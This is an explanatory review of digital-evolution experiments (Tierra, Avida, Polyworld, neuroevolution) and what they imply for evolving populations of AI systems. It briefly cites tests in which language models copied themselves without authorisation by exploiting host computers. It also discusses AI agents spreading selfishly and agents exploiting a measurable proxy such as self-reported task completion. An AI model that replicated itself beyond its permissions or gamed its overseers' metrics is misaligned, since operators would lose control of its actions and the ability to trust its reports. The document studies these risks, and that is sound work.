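# Evolved neural agents and self-replicating programs as models of AI populations

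## The two kinds of model and what they are meant to represent

Artificial life researchers study living processes by building versions of them, mostly in software. Two kinds of model from this field are relevant to what evolution might do to populations of AI systems. Self-replicating programs, also called digital organisms, copy their own code, sometimes with errors. Neural agents are simulated creatures whose actions are controlled by a neural network. Today's AI models and agents resemble each kind in some ways, and how much each resemblance matters depends on the research question.

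A digital organism in Avida, a platform that dates from 1993, is a list of computer instructions, and in the simplest experiments all it does is reproduce. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, studied organisms 15 instructions long, drawn from 26 kinds of instruction. To reproduce, such an organism adds 15 blank slots to the end of its own code. It sets a read pointer and a write pointer 15 places apart, loops over a copy instruction until a duplicate fills the blanks, and then runs an instruction that splits the duplicate off as a new organism.

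In Polyworld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s, neural agents move about a flat plain with food on it. Each agent receives an image of what lies in front of it, and its network turns the image into actions such as moving, turning, eating, fighting and mating. Actions use energy, and an agent that runs out dies. When two agents meet and both networks signal mating, the simulator produces a child. The child's genes, which specify how to build its network, are a mix of its parents' genes with some random changes.

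A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights on their connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. Changing the weights changes the network's behaviour. Language models are vastly larger networks of this general kind.

An Avida organism copies itself using a routine in its own code, so a mutation can speed the routine up or break it. In Polyworld, the simulator assembles the child, so an agent only has to stay alive and meet a mate.

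### Lewontin's three conditions

Both systems evolve by natural selection in the sense that the geneticist Richard Lewontin made standard. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects how many descendants they leave.
3. Differential reproduction: in a given environment, some variants survive and multiply at higher rates than others.

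As long as all three conditions hold, the population changes over the generations. A genome here is whatever passes from parent to offspring, such as a list of instructions, a network's weights, or the text of a prompt. An entity's fitness is the expected number of surviving copies it leaves. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that results when its members differ in fitness and pass those differences on.

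The conditions are easy to meet. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would meet them as well as genes would. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Non-living things can also meet the conditions. Lewontin described test-tube experiments on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy, in which a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical that slowed the original type to 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. Because the mutant had an advantage in only one environment, a claim that an AI system is "fit" should specify the environment.

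Avida meets the conditions through its copying routine. Mutations supply the variation, at an average rate of 0.15 per genome per generation in the 2016 experiments. Offspring inherit the parent's code. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, call this selection implicit because no experimenter scores the organisms. Experimenters can also add a task reward, usually by making the descendants of an organism copy themselves faster if it performs a logic operation on numbers from its environment.

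Polyworld meets the conditions for evolution as its agents live and reproduce. Parents' genes mix and mutate, children's neural networks are built from those genes, and agents that find food live long enough to mate more often. Fitness is implicit here too. The International Society for Artificial Life contrasts this with dog breeders, who would decide exactly how many puppies each dog has if they could. In most digital evolution, as in nature, the number of offspring depends on survival, resources and a good deal of luck.

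But dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction. When a breeder picks the gentlest puppies to breed from, gentleness varies, is inherited and affects which dogs reproduce, so the dogs become gentler. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions don't specify where variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more than others. They therefore treat the conditions as a minimum and borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, traits descend from a few parents, and success depends on an individual's own features. Showing that an AI population meets the three conditions therefore doesn't establish how Darwinian it is.

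### The four layers of an AI population

An AI population is any set of AI systems that people or other systems copy, vary, and keep or drop. It has at least four layers, and evolution looks different at each. The first is base models, which are large neural networks that developers train from scratch. The second is fine-tuned models, which are descendants made by training an existing model further. The third is the system prompt and scaffold of a language-model agent. The system prompt is the standing text instruction that shapes how the agent behaves, and the scaffold is the program code that gives the model tools, memory and a work loop. The fourth is running copies, each of which is one model at work on one job.

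| Layer | What passes on | What varies | Who removes the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Architectures, datasets and training methods, but usually no weights | Size, data mix, training recipe | The developer, by abandoning a design or retiring a model |
| Fine-tuned descendants | The parent model's weights | The same weights after further training | Developers who drop a version and users who stop choosing it |
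| Prompts and scaffolds | Text and program code | Wording, tools, order of steps | Whoever runs the agent and pays for it |
| Running copies | Weights, prompt and scaffold, normally unchanged | The job at hand and any stored memory | The operator, or software that ends the process |

Heredity is hardest to establish for base models. A fine-tuned model has an identifiable parent, but a developer may train a new base model from scratch. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that heredity holds even then, because successful architectures, datasets and training environments carry over. This meets Lewontin's criterion, which requires only a correlation between generations. Boudry and Friederich point out, however, that developers share improvements across lineages and redesign large parts at once, so lines of descent mix and selection explains less of the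 outcome.

Prompts can evolve while the underlying network stays fixed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) put twenty agents into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. All ran on the same unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their system prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market, and its replacement received a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Although the agents never learned the payment rule, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds when the market fined wrong answers. When it charged for output length and ignored errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

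When the experimenters removed agents at random as a control, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. Ten runs were too few to distinguish this rise from chance, but the language model that reworded the prompts may have been biased towards careful working. That bias could explain some of the rise in the accuracy market, but not the collapse in the other market, which went in the opposite direction.

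Running copies of a model give selection the least to act on. A thousand copies with the same prompt are closer to a thousand cells of one body than to a thousand rivals, unless each accumulates a memory that its successors inherit. Copies that never vary meet only part of Lewontin's test. People, or software that people configured, normally start and stop the copies. But *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, though it adds that this did not come from evolution.

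### When an experiment is a good analogue

The choice of model matters because evolution in computers is now used as evidence about whether selection will make AI selfish, in the sense of spreading itself at others' expense. Hendrycks thinks competition will favour such systems. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw on decades of digital evolution experiments and distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich, who doubt that selection under human control would favour selfishness, mention evolutionary robotics and genetic algorithms as areas where selection already operates in machines. Self-replicating programs and evolved controllers can both be cited in this debate, although neither was built with language models in mind.

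Roboticists who model animals have also had to decide how far to trust their models. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) starts from seven dimensions that the biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb proposed for describing a model: its relevance to a real target, the level at which it works, its generality, its abstraction, its structural accuracy, how well its behaviour matches the target's, and its physical medium. A model without structural accuracy can still match its target's behaviour, but for entirely different reasons, and then its next result is no guide to what the target will do.

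In one of Winfield's cases, John Long's group tested whether backbones evolved in early fish because a stiffer body swims better. The group built swimming robots modelled on tadpoles and let the stiffness of their tails evolve for ten generations, casting each new set of tails by hand from gelatine. They rewarded robots that reached a light quickly and circled it closely with little wobble. The team concluded that stiffer tails increased thrust and steady swimming speed. This finding can carry over to fish because they also swim by pushing a flexible tail against water. The team conceded that it had not answered under what ecological conditions backbones might evolve. The experiment provides little evidence on that question because the team chose what to reward.

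A model need not closely resemble its target, then, as long as the two share the right feature. Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a retina of eight pixels, a setup that resembles no animal. When they selected only for performance, the networks became tangled and adapted slowly to new environments. When they also selected for fewer connections, the networks split into modules and adapted faster. Winfield rates the model's structural accuracy as low and its generality as very high. Its lesson applies to brains to the extent that selection also favours fewer connections in them.

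The same test works for AI. Parasites appeared in Tierra, the self-replicating system that inspired Avida. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes them as short programs that needed other programs to reproduce. Predicting parasites among AI agents from this requires finding the corresponding feature, which is copying machinery that one agent owns and another can use. Tierra is a good analogue for that question where AI agents share such machinery, though it could still be a poor one for how agents learn.

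### Instance or simulation?

One argument for self-replicating programs, which might seem decisive, is that they actually evolve. A program in Avida copies itself, mutates, and crowds out slower copiers. In the 2016 paper, LaBar and colleagues therefore call Avida populations an instantiation of Darwinian evolution "as opposed to a simulation". If they are right, Avida lets researchers observe evolution itself, and critics cannot dismiss those observations as make-believe.

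In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, the philosopher Robert Pennock (2007) argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that practical purposes determine which properties are relevant. Whether something counts as a simulation or a real instance therefore depends on the context. Avida simulates the evolution of organisms, since it leaves out cells and chemistry, but it is also an instance of evolution, because the Darwinian mechanism is running. Pennock says the same of evolutionary engineering, in which people evolve solutions to design problems.

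The argument is too broad to decide between the two kinds of model. Lewontin's conditions don't require either instructions or networks. Polyworld's agents vary, inherit and reproduce at different rates just as Avida's organisms do, and so do the prompts in the arithmetic market. If Avida is an instance of evolution, so are Polyworld and the market. Pennock's point establishes that experiments of both kinds can count as evidence about selection in general, but not that they are evidence about AI populations in particular.

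The International Society for Artificial Life's *Introduction to Digital Evolution* compares digital evolution to evolution in plants. Nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals, because each is evolution under its own constraints. The comparison also suggests a limit, since nobody predicts the behaviour of wolves from oak trees. The philosopher of biology Philippe Huneman argues that evolutionary simulations supply only candidate explanations, because the causal processes in them may match real ones, but in the world those processes are always entangled with many others.

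### Five points of comparison

What remains is to compare features. Webb designed her list for single robots, and Winfield proposes additions for evolving populations, among them population size, how the genome maps onto body and brain, what the fitness function rewards, and whether the agents learn. For AI populations, five points matter most:

1. Inheritance. An Avida organism passes on the program it runs, and a Polyworld agent passes on genes from which the simulator builds a network. AI systems pass on weights, text, code or merely a training recipe, depending on the layer.
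2. Learning. An entity that changes during its life may or may not hand the change to its offspring, and selection acts differently in the two cases.
3. The source of fitness. Offspring may depend on competition for resources, on a reward for tasks the experimenter chose, or on a breeder's direct decision.
4. Population size. LaBar and colleagues ran 3,600 organisms at a time in their 2016 experiments, while Long's group had three robots and the arithmetic market twenty agents. In small populations luck can outweigh fitness.
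5. Designers and markets. Companies redesign AI systems on purpose, and customers pay for some and abandon others. Biologists had no reason to put either into a model of wild animals, so a close match on the other four points could still leave out much of what decides which AI systems survive.

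## Self-replicating programs: how Tierra and Avida work and what evolved in them

The first self-copying programs did not evolve. Computer viruses spread from machine to machine in the 1980s, and in the game Core War, hand-written programs competed for a computer's memory. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013), Steen Rasmussen added mutation to a version of Core War, but so many mutants were unstable that nobody could do proper experiments on them. The first successful experiments came a year later, when the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set out to create life in a computer rather than a model of life, and he defined life as anything that replicates itself and can keep evolving structures its maker did not design.

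### The rules of Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its programs use a machine language that no real computer can run, partly for safety. The real computer handles them only as data, so an evolved program cannot escape as a virus. The simulated memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions.

The language has 32 instructions, for operations like adding one to a number, copying an instruction, or jumping to another place in the code. In most machine languages, a jump carries the numerical address of its destination. Ordinary machine code nearly always breaks when it mutates, so Ray replaced these addresses with templates, which are short patterns made from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0 0 0 1 makes the system search outwards in both directions for the nearest opposite pattern, 1 1 1 0, and continue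 from there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which find each other by complementary shape. The search usually reaches 200 to 400 instructions, far enough to run into the code of neighbouring programs.

Each program in Tierra owns the block of memory it occupies and can request one more block for an offspring. Only the owner can write to a block, but any program can read and run the code in it. Almost all of Tierra's interesting results depended on this rule.

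Two mechanisms ration processor time and memory. The "slicer" gives each program in turn a slice of processor time. Ray could make the slice proportional to L^p, where L is the program's length and p is a number he chose. If p is 0, all programs get equal time, and short ones have the advantage because they have less to copy. If p is 1, time is proportional to length, and the rule favours neither short nor long programs. Once the soup is about 80% full, the "reaper" frees memory by killing the program at the top of a queue, but leaves its code in place. Newborn programs enter the queue at the bottom, and a program that keeps producing errors moves up. Badly broken programs therefore die early, and even sound ones tend to die as they age.

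Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes three sources of mutation. One random bit in the soup flips for roughly every 10,000 instructions that the system executes. Copying adds errors at a higher rate, about one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also sometimes misfire, so that an instruction to add one may add two or nothing.

Fitness in Tierra is implicit, as Ray deliberately gave the programs no score.

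### One flipped bit

Ray wrote a single program, 80 instructions long, to debug the simulator. He had given it no ability except self-replication, and it became the ancestor of everything that evolved. The label 1 1 1 1 marks its beginning and 1 1 1 0 marks its end. It reproduces as follows:

1. It finds the addresses of its two end labels and subtracts one from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
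3. It calls its copy routine, which has the label 1 1 0 0 and copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It runs a divide instruction, which gives the new block a processor of its own and ends the parent's right to write there.
5. It returns to step 2.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to produce its first offspring and 813 for each later one. A soup seeded with one ancestor fills with about 375 copies after some 400,000 instructions, and the reaper then starts deleting programs.

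The first parasite needed one mutation. Counting from zero, instruction 42 is the third symbol in the copy routine's label, 1 1 0 0. Flipping its lowest bit changes the label to 1 1 1 0, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation searches forward for its end, reaches the false label first, and computes its length as 45 instead of 80, so its offspring receive only instructions 0 to 44. They can still measure themselves, request memory and divide, but they lack the copying loop.

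Such a program cannot reproduce alone in the soup, but it can when it is next to an ancestor. When it calls the copy routine, the search for 1 1 0 0 runs past the end of its own code and finds the label inside the neighbour. The short program's processor then executes the neighbour's routine, which copies whatever program the processor's registers point to. Those registers hold the parasite's own address and length, so the routine produces another parasite. Parasites of this kind typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

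The parasite uses its own processor time, so it harms the host only through competition. Under equal time slices, a 45-instruction parasite reproduces faster than an 80-instruction host and takes up the space. This advantage disappears when hosts become rare, because most parasites are then out of range of a copy routine. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Parasites also kept communities more varied. When Ray put twenty size classes of host together, eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite, sixteen remained, including the parasite's own.

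### From resistant hosts to cheaters

In longer runs, some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, which reproduced a little among them and then quickly died out. Hosts of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance. One that Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction type, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Fourteen other 51-instruction parasites failed against the same host, so the successful parasite's advantage came from its specific change, not just its added length.

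Programs that exploited the parasites appeared next. Ray called them hyper-parasites, and the one he analysed was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. Its copy routine jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. The loop measures the hyper-parasite again after every copy, which writes its address and length into the registers. A parasite that calls this routine therefore gets one copy of itself, and from then on its processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

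Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, and the soup filled with closely related programs. Under these conditions, "social" programs of 61 instructions took over. To return to its start, a social program jumps to a label at the end of its code. The jump works only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, because the processor then lands at the end of the neighbour's code and runs on into the start of the social program. A social program cannot reproduce alone, but it can use labels of three symbols instead of four, which helps make it 24% shorter than the ancestor.

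Cheaters, programs of only 27 instructions, then exploited the arrangement. A cheater sits between two social programs, catches the processor as it passes from one to the other, and loads the registers with its own address and length. Evolution from the ancestor to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions.

Ray describes parasites as a typical outcome, but he illustrates the later stages with individual programs and doesn't say how many runs reached them. Parasitism is therefore the best-supported result. It is also the easiest to apply to AI agents, because it requires only copying machinery that others can run and a way for them to find it. Agents that load tools and scripts from a shared library might have both. The social programs depended on a feature much more specific to Tierra, a processor that continues into the next program's code when it reaches the end of the current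 one.

### Faster copying and a loophole

Evolution also made copying more efficient. Under selection for small size, the shortest self-sufficient program had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles for its first copy. The ancestor needed 839, or 5.75 times as many. Most of the gain came from having less to copy, since the program was 3.6 times shorter. The rest came from a better algorithm, which used 6.6 cycles per instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's 10.5.

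Not every run under the same settings got this far. In some, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions however long the run continued, apparently because no single small change led to anything better. Programs shrank fastest with about one copying mutation per four generations, and at higher mutation rates the population often died out.

In one very long run of fifteen billion instructions, a program evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers also use. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, updates its counters, tests whether it has finished, and jumps back to the top. The evolved loop copies three instructions before each jump, which reduces the overhead per instruction copied and brings the total from ten cycles to six.

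The same program also claimed memory it did not need. Its code was 36 instructions long, but it requested blocks of 72. In that run the slicer gave out processor time in proportion to block size, so the program got twice the time for its length. Ray meant this setting to make code length irrelevant, but it was based on the size of the block, and programs that exploited the difference spread. Someone who regulates an AI population by a measurable proxy, such as the number of tasks an agent reports as complete, takes the same kind of risk.

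### Avida and its reward table

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida at the California Institute of Technology as a scientific instrument, and it became the most widely used system for digital evolution. It differs from Tierra mainly in isolating its organisms from each other. Each Avida organism has its own processor and protected memory, and it cannot run a neighbour's code. Organisms affect each other mainly by taking up space. The world is usually a grid with one organism per cell. A newborn goes into its parent's cell or an adjacent one and kills any organism already there.

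An organism earns a task reward by reading in strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the result of a logic function on the experimenter's list. If all 32 digits are correct, the organism runs faster from then on. It can earn each reward only once in its life. Only one of the language's 26 instructions, NAND, performs logic. It compares two strings and gives 0 wherever both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function out of NANDs.

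In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues set the reward for each function at 2^n, where n is the minimum number of NAND operations needed to produce it.

| Function | The output is 1 where | Fewest NANDs | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
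| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so their exponents add up to 25 (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5). An organism that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 33.6 million) times as fast as one of equal length that performs none. In Tierra, better copying gained programs a factor of 5.75. Under this table, the experimenters' choice of functions to reward affects which organisms survive in Avida far more than skill at replication does.

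### The EQU experiment

Lenski and colleagues used EQU to study how evolution can produce a complex feature. The shortest program they could write by hand to perform EQU had 19 instructions. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions handled replication, and the other 35 did nothing. The ancestor could not perform any of the nine functions. The populations evolved for nearly 16,000 ancestral generations.

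With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, and each of the 23 had evolved several simpler functions first. Avida records every birth, so the researchers could trace a complete line of descent. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions, so EQU had evolved largely from existing parts.

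Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU evolved destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation in the organism that could perform EQU, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it.

They then ran ten populations under each of the 36 reward schemes that left one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, against 46% with the full list, but the difference was not statistically significant. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no particular simpler function had to be rewarded. But when EQU was the only rewarded function, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they produced more different genomes on average. Their organisms were smaller and reproduced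 faster, but without rewards for simpler functions, nothing preserved the partial solutions.

One objection is that the researchers arranged the rewards so that EQU would evolve. Lenski and colleagues reply that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need useful intermediate stages, and that the populations without such stages confirm this. That answers the objection for the biological question. But as a model of AI populations, the experiment is closer to the breeder scenario than Avida's reputation for natural selection suggests, because people listed the useful functions, ranked them by difficulty and doubled the reward at each level. An AI developer who rewards partial progress on a task does something similar. Open competition might not reward intermediate steps so regularly.

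### Why parasites needed new rules in Avida

Parasites evolved in Tierra although Ray had not designed them. This cannot happen in Avida because organisms cannot run each other's code, so one that loses its copying code leaves no descendants. Experimenters who want parasites in Avida have to add them as a separate class of organism. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, which used Avida, explains that free-living species there cannot evolve into pathogens, or vice versa.

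Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used such parasites to test whether they could replace graded rewards. In their version, a parasite lives inside a host and uses 80% of the host's processor cycles to copy itself. It can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic functions. Hosts must perform some function to obtain resources, but a difficult function yields no more resources than an easy one. A host can therefore become resistant by switching to a function that the parasites cannot perform.

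EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The parasites pushed hosts toward harder functions by keeping their old abilities. Otherwise, hosts could have escaped by switching back and forth between two easy functions. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, so a host that returned to an easy function met parasites already able to infect it. The functions that parasites did not yet perform were mostly the harder ones.

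Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the parasites. In one treatment, they froze the parasite population from halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the parasites' recorded history, so that the parasites changed but could not respond to the new hosts. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond. In further runs, they paired single hosts with single parasites, which removed the population's store of old abilities. These hosts did no better than hosts that had never met a parasite.

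So pressure from other evolving programs can build complexity without a designer setting rewards for increasingly complex tasks. In Avida, though, people wrote the rule that made infection possible and set the parasite's share at 80%. A Tierra parasite only uses a routine belonging to its host. Anyone who cites "parasites in digital evolution" as a warning about AI should say which kind they mean, because only Tierra's appeared unplanned.

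### Replicators that nobody wrote

Both platforms start from a working replicator that a person wrote, because experimenters had assumed that chance would never produce one. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) checked this assumption for Avida by testing every possible program of eight instructions, about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could replicate, roughly one in 228 million, and no program of seven instructions could. The starting replicator also affected what evolved later. The 914 replicators fell into two families with different copying methods, and only one family ever evolved logic functions.

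In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no hand-written ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language extends Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. At each step the system picks two programs, joins them end to end and runs the result. Since code and data share the same string, the joined program can overwrite any part of itself. The system then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. It never adds or removes programs, and it doesn't score them.

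To detect replicators, the researchers measured how much structure the soup contained beyond the frequencies of individual bytes. They subtracted the soup's compressed size per byte from its entropy per byte, which depends only on those frequencies. The difference is close to zero for random noise and rises sharply when many copies of one program fill the soup, because repeated copies compress very well.

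The jump occurred within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Replicators present by chance in the starting soup cannot explain this. When the researchers planted a replicator at the start, 22% of runs made the jump within 128 rounds. If the 400 random soups that jumped had all started with a working replicator, around 88 should have jumped that early, but only 3 did. Replicators arose about as often without random mutation, and in about half of the runs when the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings in advance. They arose mainly through programs rewriting themselves and each other.

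Replicators arose in a version of the language Forth too, where a one-byte program can copy itself. Almost every run there made the transition to replicators within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in an emulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The early Z80 replicators copied themselves a little at a time, and later ones that used the chip's instructions for copying whole stretches of memory usually displaced them. Replicators never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes. None appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. The researchers suspect that the length of the simplest replicator largely determines whether one will arise, though other factors probably matter too.

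These experiments weaken the assumption that self-replication in software always begins with someone who intends it, but only for worlds where a few instructions can make a copy and nothing stops one program from overwriting another. The result would be relevant to AI agents to the extent that a short series of ordinary actions could copy an agent and start the copy running.

### Does complexity stop growing?

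Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Critics say that digital evolution starts well and then stops producing anything new. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) proposed a statistical test that sorts evolving systems into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. The test uses a population's diversity and the rate at which it produces and accumulates adaptive novelties. Maley reports in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that they argued the fossil record shows unbounded activity and no known artificial system does.

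Russell Standish measured complexity in Tierra directly. A long program need not be complex, since much of its code may do nothing. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, therefore counts how many programs of the same length would behave in exactly the same way. If L is the length and W is the number of equivalent programs, the complexity in instructions is

C = L − log₃₂ W

where 32 is the number of instructions in the language. Suppose a program has 80 instructions and 20 of them could be anything at all. Then W is 32^20 and C is 80 − 20 = 60. To decide whether two programs behave alike, Standish let each of them interact in pairs with other programs from the same run and compared the outcomes.

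In a run of six billion instructions that gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not grow. The ancestor had a complexity score of about 70. A 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions scored about 34, so more than nine-tenths of its length was junk.

The slicer setting may partly explain this. Equal time slices put longer programs at a disadvantage, even when the extra instructions are useful, while slices fully proportional to program length remove any disadvantage from carrying useless ones. Standish's follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, tried values of p from 0.9 to 1 and got the best results at 0.95 to 0.96. In the most successful run, one program reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity within the first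 50 million instructions, but after about four billion only simple programs appeared. Standish also replaced Tierra's random-number routine with physical randomness from the computer's hardware, arguing that a closed algorithm cannot create new information. The pilot was too small to show whether this helped.

Ray's own evidence seems to conflict with this. He presents the unrolled loop as a case of increasing complexity, because the program packs a more intricate algorithm into less than half the space. On Standish's measure, a program's score cannot exceed its length, so this one could score at most 36, about half the ancestor's score. The two assessments differ because Ray is describing how cleverly the parts work together, while Standish is measuring how many instructions have to be exactly right.

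Another explanation for why evolution stalls is that the environment is too simple. Programs in Tierra have little to do except copy themselves and exploit each other, and they soon exhaust the possibilities. Adami's group gave Avida's organisms logic problems to solve, and complexity then increased. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* objects that these tasks are imposed from outside to keep evolution from stagnating, whereas Tierra's programs create problems for each other by interacting. With a list of nine functions, a population that masters them all also has no further reward to gain. Instead of writing a list, Ray tried to enrich the environment by running Tierra across the Internet. According to Standish, Ray's team kept multicellular programs going despite mutation but did not get the growth in complexity it wanted.

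The levelling off is weak evidence that AI populations will level off too, because Tierra's environment stayed the same for billions of instructions, while people keep giving AI systems new tasks, tools and data. It is better evidence against the assumption that replication, mutation and competition are enough to produce ever more capable programs.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which passed the test for unbounded activity, and found them so unimpressive that he concluded the test must be missing something. *Creativity in Evolution* accepts that some artificial systems keep producing new, successful individuals, but finds that the kinds of innovation in these systems, including Tierra, are fairly restricted. Standish came to think that researchers should measure the whole community of programs in Tierra instead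 of each program separately, though he had no good theory of how to do it. In his reading of the fossil record, there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex over the past 540 million years, while ecosystems plainly have.

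## Neural agents in simulated worlds: how they live, reproduce and evolve

Because the simulator does the copying, a neural agent's main task is to stay alive long enough to reproduce. Most of these worlds share the same cycle:

1. The agent senses its surroundings. It receives a list of numbers that describe, for example, nearby food, nearby agents and its own energy.
2. Its neural network turns these numbers into an action, such as moving, eating or attacking.
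3. The action costs energy, and so does simply staying alive. Food restores energy.
4. An agent that meets the conditions for reproduction gets an offspring. In most recent worlds, the offspring's network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes to the weights.
5. An agent that runs out of energy or grows too old dies.

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which agents live on a grid and eat grass. Each agent's neural network has eleven inputs and selects one of five actions, and running the network itself uses energy. An agent reproduces without a mate once it is old enough and has enough energy, unless the population has reached its maximum. Parents stay alive alongside their offspring, and the run ends when every agent is dead.

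Changing networks by mutation and selection in this way, instead of by training, is called neuroevolution.

### Scored generations and continuous worlds

Most neuroevolution is episodic, meaning that the experimenter scores all the agents, chooses parents by their scores, and resets the world for the next generation instead of running it continuously. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) is typical. It evolves 150 agents for 400 generations. In each generation, the 15 agents with the highest scores become parents, the best two survive, and 148 offspring replace the rest. All generations face the same set of environments. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) averages each agent's score over ten trials so that agents don't adapt to the quirks of a single trial.

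A non-episodic run never resets the world or the population. Agents are born and die at different times, and the population can grow, shrink or disappear. If one generation eats all the food, the next starves. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, argue that resets make it impossible to study this feedback between a population and its surroundings. They also explain that scores and resets usually go together because ranking agents is fair only if they all had the same time to earn their scores, which separate generations guarantee.

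Both designs have counterparts in AI. A developer who tests twenty versions of an agent on a fixed benchmark and keeps the best one is running an episodic experiment. Deployment is closer to a non-episodic run, because the effects of earlier versions, such as the code they wrote and the customers they lost, persist when the next version arrives.

Pichler and Cañamero (2007), in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*, dropped the usual scoring of agents because a good score is hard to design. It has to reward both the final behaviour and useful steps towards it, and designing such a score may be as hard as solving the task. In their world, each agent's neural network has an output that moves energy from the agent's supply into a store for reproduction. When the store is full enough, the simulator places an imperfect copy of the agent nearby. An agent therefore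 controls when it reproduces and how much energy it invests. But Pichler and Cañamero acknowledge that their agents do not replicate themselves, so the experimenter still has to write a rule that determines which agents reproduce. Every neural world needs such a rule, and the choice of rule affects what evolves.

### Polyworld

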